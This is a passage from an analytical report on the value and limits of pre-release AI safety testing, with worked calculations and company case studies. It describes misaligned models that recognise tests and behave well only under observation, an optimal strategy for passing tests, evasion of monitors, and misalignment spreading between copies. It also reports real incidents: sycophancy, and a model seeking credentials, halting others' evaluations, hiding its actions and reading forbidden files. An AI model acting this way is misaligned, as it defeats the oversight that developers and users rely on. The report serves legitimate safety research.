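The discussion so far has taken the catch rate as given. To measure it, testers need models they know to be misaligned, and they don't yet know whether the new model is. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to produce the harm in question, and notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. A reported rate would still describe only the reference model, so the developer has to judge whether it holds for the new one.

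Call the probability that it does the *carry-over*. Suppose a test caught 90% of misaligned versions of the old model, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1. If the result carries over, the catch rate on the new model is also 0.9. If it doesn't, suppose the test can no longer tell the two kinds apart and flags a misaligned model as rarely as an aligned one, with probability 0.1. With a carry-over of one half, the effective catch rate is

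0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

This test is worth 0.203. With full carry-over it would be worth 0.443, so doubt about whether the old result still applies removes more than half of the test's worth. Below a carry-over of about 8%, the test is worth nothing.

The low threshold of 8% applies only to a developer that would have deployed anyway and is using the old test as an alarm. At a prior of 0.93, the developer would hold back without the test, and a clean result could justify release only if the carry-over were at least 38%. A flag from an old test can therefore be worth acting on even when carry-over is too weak for a clean result to justify release.

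The calculation may also overstate the test's value. A new model that is better at avoiding detection might never raise a flag, while an honest but clumsy model sometimes would. In that case, with a carry-over of one half, the effective catch rate is 0.45 and the test is worth 0.173. The minimum carry-over for a developer at 0.97 rises to 18%. Kaur likewise warns that the rate measured on the reference model is too high if the new model behaves differently when it infers that it is under test.

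### Testing first or reversing later

Perfect early evidence loses half its worth when the developer can recover half the loss from a misaligned model, as the previous section showed. An imperfect test loses a larger share, because recovery reduces the test's benefit but not the loss from its false alarms. At a prior of 0.97, the benefit of the 0.5/0.1 test falls from 0.300 to 0.150 while the loss from its false alarms stays at 0.097, so its worth drops from 0.203 to 0.053. The test is worth nothing once the developer can recover about 68% of the loss from a misaligned model.

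For this developer, early tests and the ability to reverse are therefore substitutes, because having one reduces the worth of the other. The relation changes when the developer is less confident. The table shows the expected value of the best policy with the 0.5/0.1 test, with half the loss recoverable, and with both.

| Prior | Neither | Test only | Reversal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.370 | 0.573 | 0.670 | 0.723 |
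| 0.93 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.230 | 0.487 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.310 |

At 0.93, the test and reversal together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. At 0.90, neither justifies a release alone, but together they do. The test screens out some misaligned models, and reversal limits the damage from those that get through. So the argument "we can always roll it back, so we need fewer tests" works only for a developer already confident enough to deploy without either.

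### Why a little evidence can be worth nothing

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a test with a catch rate of 0.1 carries no information. At a prior of 0.97, the test is worth nothing until its catch rate reaches 0.162, after which each further percentage point adds 0.006 to its worth. The test with a catch rate of 0.15 therefore carries some information but is worth nothing. Economists have studied this effect for decades. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, describes the general case, in which evidence that barely moves the prior is worthless if there are finitely many options and the prior is not at a point where the best option switches.

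Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that something similar can hold even when the decision-maker can adjust a choice by tiny amounts. Suppose a developer chooses how widely to release a model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ideal is 1 if the alignment method works and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is the square of the distance from the ideal. The best choice then equals the probability that the method works. Evidence that is equally likely to move this probability up or down by δ reduces the expected loss by δ². A shift of one percentage point is worth 0.0001, and a shift of ten points is worth a hundred times as much. A small shift is worth almost nothing because the developer had already made the best choice given its earlier evidence, and a slight adjustment from there gains very little.

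Chade and Schlee (2001) set out the theorem's conditions in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many possible states and results. The evidence must strengthen smoothly from nothing, and the best choice must change continuously as it does, starting from a single choice that is the same whatever the result. Under these conditions, the marginal value of information is zero at the start. If information is ever worth anything, its marginal value must therefore rise over some range. Buyers will then avoid small quantities, and their demand can jump as the price falls.

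Chade and Schlee extended the theorem beyond the finite case but showed that it fails easily. In one of their examples, a little evidence means a small chance of a conclusive result. A test that catches only 1% of misaligned models but never raises a false alarm provides this kind of evidence, and at a prior of 0.97 it is worth 0.006. In another example, the decision-maker starts out indifferent, like a developer exactly at the deployment threshold. That developer gains from any test whose catch rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. Even so, they concluded that increasing returns are hard to rule out in a general model, and showed that redefining the unit of information doesn't remove the problem if even the first unit has a positive marginal cost.

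Whitmeyer's criticism goes further. He measures the amount of information by how far it is expected to move the decision-maker's beliefs, and lets the decision-maker choose the most useful information of a given amount. Then the first unit always has positive value, and each further unit is worth no more than the one before. If the decision-maker instead gets the least useful information of that amount, the first units are almost always worthless.

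On these results, a developer with a small testing budget should prefer a small chance of decisive evidence to the certainty of weak evidence. At a prior of 0.97, one chance in twenty of perfect evidence is worth 0.03, while a test that can never change the decision is worth nothing, even if it is certain to produce a result. Weak tests can still be useful in combination. Two independent tests, each with a catch rate of 0.15 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, are worthless alone, but together they are worth 0.004 if the developer holds back when both raise a flag. That gain is small and depends on the tests being independent.

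### Many tests with one blind spot

Developers run many tests, and a long list of clean results is reassuring if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose ten such tests each have a catch rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. The developer should hold back when three or more tests flag the model. This rule catches about 95% of misaligned models and raises false alarms on 7% of aligned ones. At a prior of 0.97, the ten tests together are worth 0.50, close to the 0.60 of perfect evidence.

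Now suppose the tests share a blind spot. Half of all misaligned models are of a kind that no test can distinguish from an aligned model, and each test catches models in the other half with probability 0.9. Each test still has an overall catch rate of 0.5 and is still worth 0.203, so examining the tests one at a time would not reveal the blind spot. But two of these tests together are worth 0.236, and ten are worth 0.30, about one and a half times as much as one. A thousand are also worth 0.30, because extra tests remove false alarms and chance misses but can't detect the models in the blind spot.

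In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of dependent sources giving numerical estimates is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The upper limits on the information such a set can provide tend to be remarkably low, so the decision-maker can remain far short of perfect information however many sources are added.

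The same thing happens inside a single test. Benchmark writers often produce a family of prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. At that correlation, a family of any size is worth at most ten independent prompts. In red-teaming, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred greatly overstates the evidence.

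Some evidence, though thin, suggests that AI safety methods share blind spots. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions are shared. This matters because ten safeguards that each fail independently with probability 0.1 all fail together once in ten billion cases, but if their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail in one case out of ten. Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and covers techniques for making models safe, not tests, so it supports the worry about tests only by analogy.

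They also recommend giving priority to techniques that fail in different circumstances, even if each is less reliable. The arithmetic supports choosing tests the same way. After ten tests with the shared blind spot, an eleventh like them adds less than 0.001. A different kind of test that can detect the half of misaligned models hidden from those ten adds 0.053, even if its catch rate is only 0.5 and its false-alarm rate is 0.1.

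### A model that recognises the test

The most worrying blind spot of any test that works by observing behaviour is that a misaligned model might behave well whenever it recognises a test and misbehave only in real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and it runs 1,000 tests, all of which the assistant passes. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code on a random 1% of tasks, this result cuts the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000, but if a misaligned assistant can always recognise a test, the chance stays at 50%. A model could do this without desires or consciousness. It only has to act as though it were reasoning strategically, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when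 their software detected an emissions test.

More testing of the same kind does not solve this problem. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot, in general, separate an aligned model from one that complies only under observation, because some information reveals that the model is being tested. That information can be subtle, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes any systematic difference between testing and ordinary use in the prompts, their structure or the noise in the interaction.

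But a test that cannot settle the question may still be worth a good deal, as the 0.5/0.1 test was. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) uses a formal model to show when tests keep some worth against an AI that is trying to pass them. A developer runs N tests, each imitating the real task, and deploys the AI if it behaves well in all of them. An aligned AI always behaves well. A misaligned AI gets a payoff of R if it misbehaves once deployed, −1 if it is deployed and behaves well, and 0 if the developer never deploys it. It gets nothing from misbehaving in a test.

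If a misaligned AI knows when it is being tested, it behaves well in every test and misbehaves once deployed, so the tests are worthless no matter how many there are.

Now suppose that it can't tell a test from the real task and doesn't remember earlier tests. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*. It would be a strange thing to assume about a person, but a developer can run many copies of an AI from the same saved state. The AI now has to behave well with the same probability, g, every time. If g is 1, it passes every test but also behaves well once deployed, which it dislikes. If g is 0, it fails the first test. Its expected payoff is the chance of passing, multiplied by what it can expect after that:

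g^N × [ (1 − g)R − g ].

This is highest when

g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1),

and the catch rate of the whole set of tests is 1 − g^N. For R = 9, one test catches the misaligned AI with probability 0.55, ten tests with probability 0.87, and fifty with probability 0.998. There are no false alarms in this model, so with the base numbers and a prior of 0.97 the catches from ten tests are worth 0.52. More tests make the AI behave better in each one, because it is more likely to be in a test at any given moment, but the developer also gets more chances to catch it, and this second effect always wins.

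It wins more slowly when the AI has more to gain. As R grows without limit, the catch rate for any large number of tests falls towards 63%. Kovařík and colleagues' coding assistant is this limiting case if it is indifferent between behaving well in deployment and never being deployed. With 1,000 tests that it can't recognise, it misbehaves on about one task in 1,000 and has a 37% chance of passing every test. The naive calculation puts that chance at only 1 in 20,000.

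The tests also limit how often an AI that passes them is likely to misbehave. Over 10,000 real tasks, the assistant that passed would write insecure code about ten times. That may be tolerable in a low-stakes setting. But if one piece of insecure code is enough to cause the whole loss, the limit doesn't help, because the chance of completing all 10,000 tasks without one is about 1 in 20,000.

A developer could also keep an AI unsure whether it is being tested by letting it remember everything but choosing the number of tests at random. Chen and colleagues show that this works only if the developer can commit in advance to deploying at the chosen moment. At the last point where deployment could happen, a misaligned AI knows that it is not in a test and will certainly misbehave. A clean record up to then provides no evidence about alignment, so a developer that was unwilling to deploy at the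 start has no reason to deploy now. The same reasoning then rules out deployment at each earlier point. With imperfect recall, the developer can catch misaligned AIs without committing in advance.

Real models will pick up some clues about whether they are being tested or deployed. Chen and colleagues prove that noisy clues don't stop the catch rate from approaching 1 as the number of tests grows, provided that everything the AI might observe in deployment also turns up in the tests with some minimum probability. This holds even if the AI recognises some tests with certainty, as long as the developer runs enough others. The condition fails if the AI can see something in deployment that could not appear in a test. Suppose this happens with probability q. The AI can then behave well until it sees such a sign. This plan is worth qR − (1 − q) to it on average after deployment, which is positive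 when q is greater than 1/(R + 1). For R = 9, that threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, when there are many tests, the AI behaves well in all of them, and adding more doesn't help.

Developers tend to worry that tests look unrealistic, and by this argument they should worry at least as much that deployment looks unmistakably real. Kovařík and colleagues mention a partial remedy, which is to restrict what the model encounters in deployment to match what it encountered in testing. But a model with live access to the world will probably encounter something that no tester could have faked. *AGI Ruin* warns of the extreme case, a real chance to overpower the operators, which a tester would have great difficulty imitating convincingly.

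The model leaves out other ways for tests to fail. Its developer always recognises bad behaviour, but a real one might miss harm that looks like an honest mistake. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, misbehaving with no risk of detection, which leaves a misaligned AI with no reason ever to comply fully. Chen and colleagues point out that an AI might also be less restrained if it expected the developer to replace it with another AI with similar goals. It would then lose little by failing a test.

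*Friend or Foe* (2025) looks for ways to limit what an AI of unknown alignment can do with its information, instead of trying to detect misalignment. This reduces L directly and doesn't depend on fooling the AI. The kind of testing Chen and colleagues describe requires tasks that the developer can imitate convincingly, that have no real consequences during a test, and whose results the developer can judge. A mathematical proof is easy to check, but projects that involve planning over months are much harder to imitate or judge, and they may be where a capable model is most useful.

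## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

The last section used invented error rates. To find real ones, a developer has to write down what its tests predict and then check those predictions against how the model behaves after release. OpenAI has done this for several of its models.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method they call deployment simulation. They take a large random sample of real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. The share of replies showing a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of how common it will be after release. Once the model is public, the same grading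 model counts the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It leaves out business customers, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

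For the earlier models, the team made its forecasts in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release it improved the simulation, and it registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the April forecasts were blind to the outcome, but they came too late to inform the release.

### Forecasts against real use

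The simulation was best at predicting which faults would become more or less common. Across the three changes of model, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had provoked misbehaviour before, did so in 7. Three of its six misses were on extremist content, where the prompts drew no unsafe answers from any model and so gave no direction. Without extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the usual test in 7, a much smaller gap. With the small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

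OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts of fault rates. Across 60 pairs of fault and model, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because fault rates range from a few to a few hundred per 100,000 replies and their order changes little from one model to the next. Almost any sensible forecast will therefore correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

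The team had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than this forecast of "no change", but overall it wasn't. It was slightly worse on average, though closer for 11 of the 20 faults. Those 11 included 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. The simulation was more accurate than estimates based on the adversarial prompts in 6 of 9 categories. That result is just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected an error after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat it as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, were not clearly better than either alternative.

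The table gives some of the hits and misses, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while a forecast of "no change" would have missed it. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in its web browser tool and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

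To find the source of the prediction errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The simulated rates should have matched the real ones but often didn't, and this mismatch explains most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between their software and the software that serves ChatGPT. A constant bias of this kind does less harm to predictions of whether a rate will rise or fall, because those compare one simulated rate with another.

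How much the errors matter depends on how close the forecast is to the rate at which the developer would hold the model back. If that rate is 100 cases per 100,000 replies, a forecast of 2 could be twenty times too low without changing the decision, but if a forecast of 50 were 2.5 times too low, the true rate would be 125, which is over the limit.

There is less evidence on how well audits find unknown faults. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been running the audit then. This is only one success, judged in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common.

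### Agents and outside testers

Agents are harder to test than chat. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services. They then asked a third model to pick the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the tool simulator had none of these aids.

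One simulation used 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 produced rates of misaligned behaviour close to the real ones, and the simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories. It is a good sign when a simulation looks realistic, but matching an old model's rates doesn't establish that it will predict a new model's rates correctly.

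Outsiders have no access to private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In the main study's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent private data, which is surprisingly good for chats two or three years old. But for the six faults most connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others.

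Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies, and compared the result with rankings from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings were almost the same for the 11 models that appeared in both (a rank correlation of 0.97). They don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something general about a model's safety, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up or going along with bad requests. If it is the second, a good overall score in a high-stakes audit may be only weak evidence about high-stakes failures.

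### The sampling limit

A developer can only forecast a fault this way if it is common enough to count. Suppose that it occurs in a fraction q of replies, independently of one another. The chance that N replies contain no case is (1 − q)^N, or roughly e^(−qN). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this has to fall to 0.05, which requires

N ≈ 3/q.

If a fault appears in none of N sampled replies, the developer can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/N. A sample of 100,000 replies is therefore likely to reveal any fault with a rate above about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000.

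Noticing a new kind of fault takes more than one case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably spot a new kind once it had occurred ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. They needed about 700,000 conversations to get down to the same 0.003%, and at that rate they could expect 20 cases among them.

A developer would have to simulate 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in ten million. Even a clean test of that size is reassuring only if it is long compared with the deployment. If a model will handle M conversations and a test of N conversations finds no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the expected number of failures in deployment is below 3M/N. For a test as long as the deployment, that limit is three. To bring the chance of even one failure below 5%, the test would have to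 be nearly 60 times as long as the deployment. So when a single failure would cause the whole loss, clean tests barely help a developer reach the threshold for deployment.

Some failures that developers worry about are this rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that monitoring of early versions of the model found clear attempts to cover up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. Anthropic's automated audit of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, consisted of about 4,100 sessions. A random sample of that size would reveal faults that occur in as few as about 1 in 1,400 sessions. The audit instead puts the model in situations chosen to provoke misbehaviour, which may raise the rate a great deal, but only if somebody thinks of the right situations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 accepts that some behaviours are too rare for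 any feasible number of sessions to characterise, and calls this an inherent limit of behavioural tests.

Statisticians can partly get around the limit by sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose that the one-in-ten-million failure happens only when an agent has found a password it should not use, which occurs in one conversation in 10,000. Within those conversations the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so testing 3,000 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing a case. The developer then divides the measured rate by 10,000 to get the overall rate. Williams and colleagues propose this as a next step and cite several attempts to estimate rare behaviour, including Jones and colleagues' *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025) and Angell and colleagues' *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (2026). They also point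 out that if a new model can do things its predecessors could not, the dangerous situation may not occur in any old conversation, leaving nothing to sample more heavily.

### How often models recognise a test

A forecast also goes wrong if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognises tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment and, separately, for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about graders or oversight.

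| Source of the transcripts | Copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

(Reward hacking means getting a good score by a trick that the scorer did not intend.)

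The first column partly reflects superficial clues, because the copy relied mostly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The 26.8% comes almost entirely from one of the fifteen scheming tests, one that gives the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. Only one of the other fourteen was above 4%.

Simulated deployment looks much better on all three measures, as expected of a test built from real conversations. It comes close to meeting the condition in Chen and colleagues' model that tests should include everything an AI might see in deployment. However, in this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. When a developer tests a new model, an older one has written the earlier replies, and the new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

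A model can also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic looked for such suspicion in Mythos Preview by reading the model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, it found evidence that the model had privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic judged this rate low enough for the tests, together with its other evidence, to give a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model's behaviour. It had not applied the method to earlier models, so it had no earlier rate to compare with the 29%.

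Whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour matters more than how often it suspects one. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested in Mythos Preview and reran the tests. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test. By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, a developer could still catch such a model in the 71% of transcripts with no sign of suspicion, provided those transcripts include the sort of opportunity that would lead it to misbehave. However, the tests with the opportunities most likely to prompt misbehaviour may also be the easiest to recognise as tests.

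The problem persists in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, and says this awareness is not always visible in what the model writes. Mythos 5.1 mentioned being tested about as often as its predecessors, and in some cases its internal activity showed that it took a conversation for a test when its words did not. These measures differ from the one behind the 29%, so they don't show whether that figure has risen.

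Tests are sometimes useless because the model recognises them as tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company declined to publish full results from scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model's responses had often identified the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency.

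### The argument from earlier models

Real use of earlier models avoids many of these problems. It produces far more data than any test, nobody has to make it look real, and it counts as early evidence for the next model. Anthropic's risk update for Mythos Preview uses this evidence to argue from continuity. According to the update, Anthropic's earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, were not good enough at deception to hide a consistent harmful goal across so much use. If any had had one, Anthropic would have seen warning signs, and it saw none. The update concludes that Anthropic's way of making models tends to produce models without such goals, so Mythos Preview probably lacks them too.

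Anthropic gave the comparison with Opus 4.6 less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in capability than earlier releases. It still treated the comparison as some evidence, since the parts of development that matter most for alignment supported it. In the same document, Anthropic warns that alignment is very sensitive to the details of the last stages of training, so the document's conclusions might not hold even for a similar later model. That warning seems to apply equally to conclusions carried over from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

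Growing capability weakens the argument in a second way, because a clean record means less if the model could have hidden its faults. If a misaligned model had a 95% chance of revealing itself in use, a clean record would divide the odds of misalignment by 20. If a more capable model had only a 60% chance, its clean record would divide them by 2.5. There are signs that models are getting better at hiding misbehaviour. When Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, it succeeded about one time in six, even though the monitor could read its reasoning. Mythos Preview did about as well, and the other models in the comparison did worse.

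Testers can also miss misbehaviour that is already in their results. An outside partner testing Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards, found that the model had used a flaw in its sealed-off environment to read files it should not have reached. The partner then searched its older results and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing without anyone noticing. Anthropic rated the incident as minor.

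Applying alignment evidence from an older model to a new one is safest when the new model is no more capable. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used this argument, noting that the model showed no new worrying traits and was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had a rating of very low alignment risk. Evidence of greater risk also carries over between models. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in tests of its models' hacking ability.

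### Evidence that expires

Even an accurate forecast may describe only the start of a deployment. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical fault varied more within one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during this period, which may explain some of the variation.

The model's motivations might change as well. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes how this could happen. A model that honestly passed its tests is given a very ambitious task in real use, with more computing power and freedom than it had in any test. In rare cases, one copy of the model adopts a harmful long-term goal. It leaves traces in shared code or memory files, and other copies read them and pursue similar aims. An ambitious goal also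 gives that copy a reason to recruit others. More capable models might do so by rewriting other copies' instructions or tampering with the servers they run on.

A model that changes in this way never had to deceive its testers, because it had nothing to hide during testing. Redwood therefore considers this the most likely way for a model to end up consistently working against its developer in the near future. Redwood treats an episode with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, as a mild precedent. For a while, Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, where it could read its own earlier posts and people's reactions to them.

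Spread between copies would also make the sampling arithmetic unreliable, because it assumes that failures are independent. If each affected copy affects R others on average, and R is below 1, one original case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, or ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the number can keep growing until somebody stops it. Testing single replies can show how often a first case arises, but not how large R is.

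Redwood Research thinks this is quite unlikely with current models, which are still unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. Anthropic's risk update makes much the same argument. Redwood says this update is the only company risk report to discuss spread, but objects that its overall risk estimate doesn't take spread into account. Redwood expects models to overcome these limits soon, and doesn't think a lack of trouble in past deployments would then be very reassuring. Repeating the audits throughout the deployment would at least keep the evidence current.

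### Where early tests help most

Tests before release work well for faults that are common, that arise in situations similar to past use, and that a grader can recognise. Most of these faults have a high recoverable share, and a developer could also find and correct them soon after release. Early evidence is worth most for rare, severe failures that nobody can undo, but sampling rarely finds these, particularly if they depend on new abilities or on the model being sure that the situation is real.

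For these failures, a developer can at least run the kind of positive control Kaur recommends, checking whether its auditors notice a model trained to misbehave. Anthropic had done this four times by April 2026, and its auditors found the problem the first three times. In the fourth test, the model inserted bugs into code only after several sessions that shared a memory file, and the auditors missed it. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the behaviour, but that monitoring only works once a model is in use.

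## What has happened when deployment went ahead before the evidence was in?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both deployed models and then learned, from monitoring or from users, that the models behaved worse than tests had suggested. Since 2025, they have published several accounts with enough detail to compare what the company knew when it decided to deploy with what it learned later.

### An update that users liked

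On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them, even when this fed their anger or encouraged rash decisions. A week later the company published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company released the new version because of the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

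A bigger trial would probably not have helped. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A more sycophantic version would therefore tend to do better in a trial of whether users liked it. For this fault, the trial's catch rate may even have been lower than its false-alarm rate, in which case the good result was evidence that the fault was present.

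The remaining evidence was the testers' unease. In hindsight OpenAI should clearly have listened, but how much the unease was worth at the time depends on how often testers find a model slightly off when nothing is wrong, and nobody has published that rate. If they say it about most updates, their unease is little evidence of a problem. Still, OpenAI could have taken a few days to find out what bothered them, and even a weak warning can justify delaying a modest improvement that long.

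Users supplied the evidence over the weekend, after the model had been deployed. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could not take back the advice people had already received, but the rollback probably ended most of the harm. The company then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good.

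### One day of checks, six weeks of use

Until early 2026, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Claude Mythos Preview looked so capable in training that, for 24 hours, the company let only a small group test the first usable version and kept it out of the tools in which models act on their own. The group ran about a dozen assessments at the same time. According to Anthropic, these included a larger version of its automated audit, the same audit with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed, a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff, and attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights.

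The results were mostly good. The model refused to help with theft even under pressure, and the testers found no sign of a consistent harmful goal. But they found that it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have done work it had not. The testers recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

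Anthropic had seen a few dozen significant incidents by 7 April, when it published its system card. Typically the model took drastic measures to get past an obstacle in a task. It searched for credentials it hadn't been given. It publicly posted internal technical material against a colleague's wishes. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped everyone's evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. On rare occasions it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to do its assigned tasks by bad means and wasn't pursuing a hidden goal.

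Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them. The 24-hour check had missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only in monitored use. One reason was that the automated auditor does not simulate very long sessions well, and much of the behaviour occurred in them. The small group of testers also used the model in fewer ways than a whole company does, and the one-day deadline encouraged them to look for blatant failures. The behaviour was also rare. Monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions. Even at exactly that rate, testers would need about 30,000 realistic completions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A longer check would have reduced the time pressure and given testers more chances to see rare behaviour, but it would not have done much to fix the auditor's weakness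 in long sessions.

Here too there had been a hint, as monitoring of the training run had shown the model cheating in loosely similar ways. This worried Anthropic, but the company couldn't tell whether the behaviour would carry over to real work. A review covering much of the training found attempts to get past network restrictions in about 1 in 2,000 episodes.

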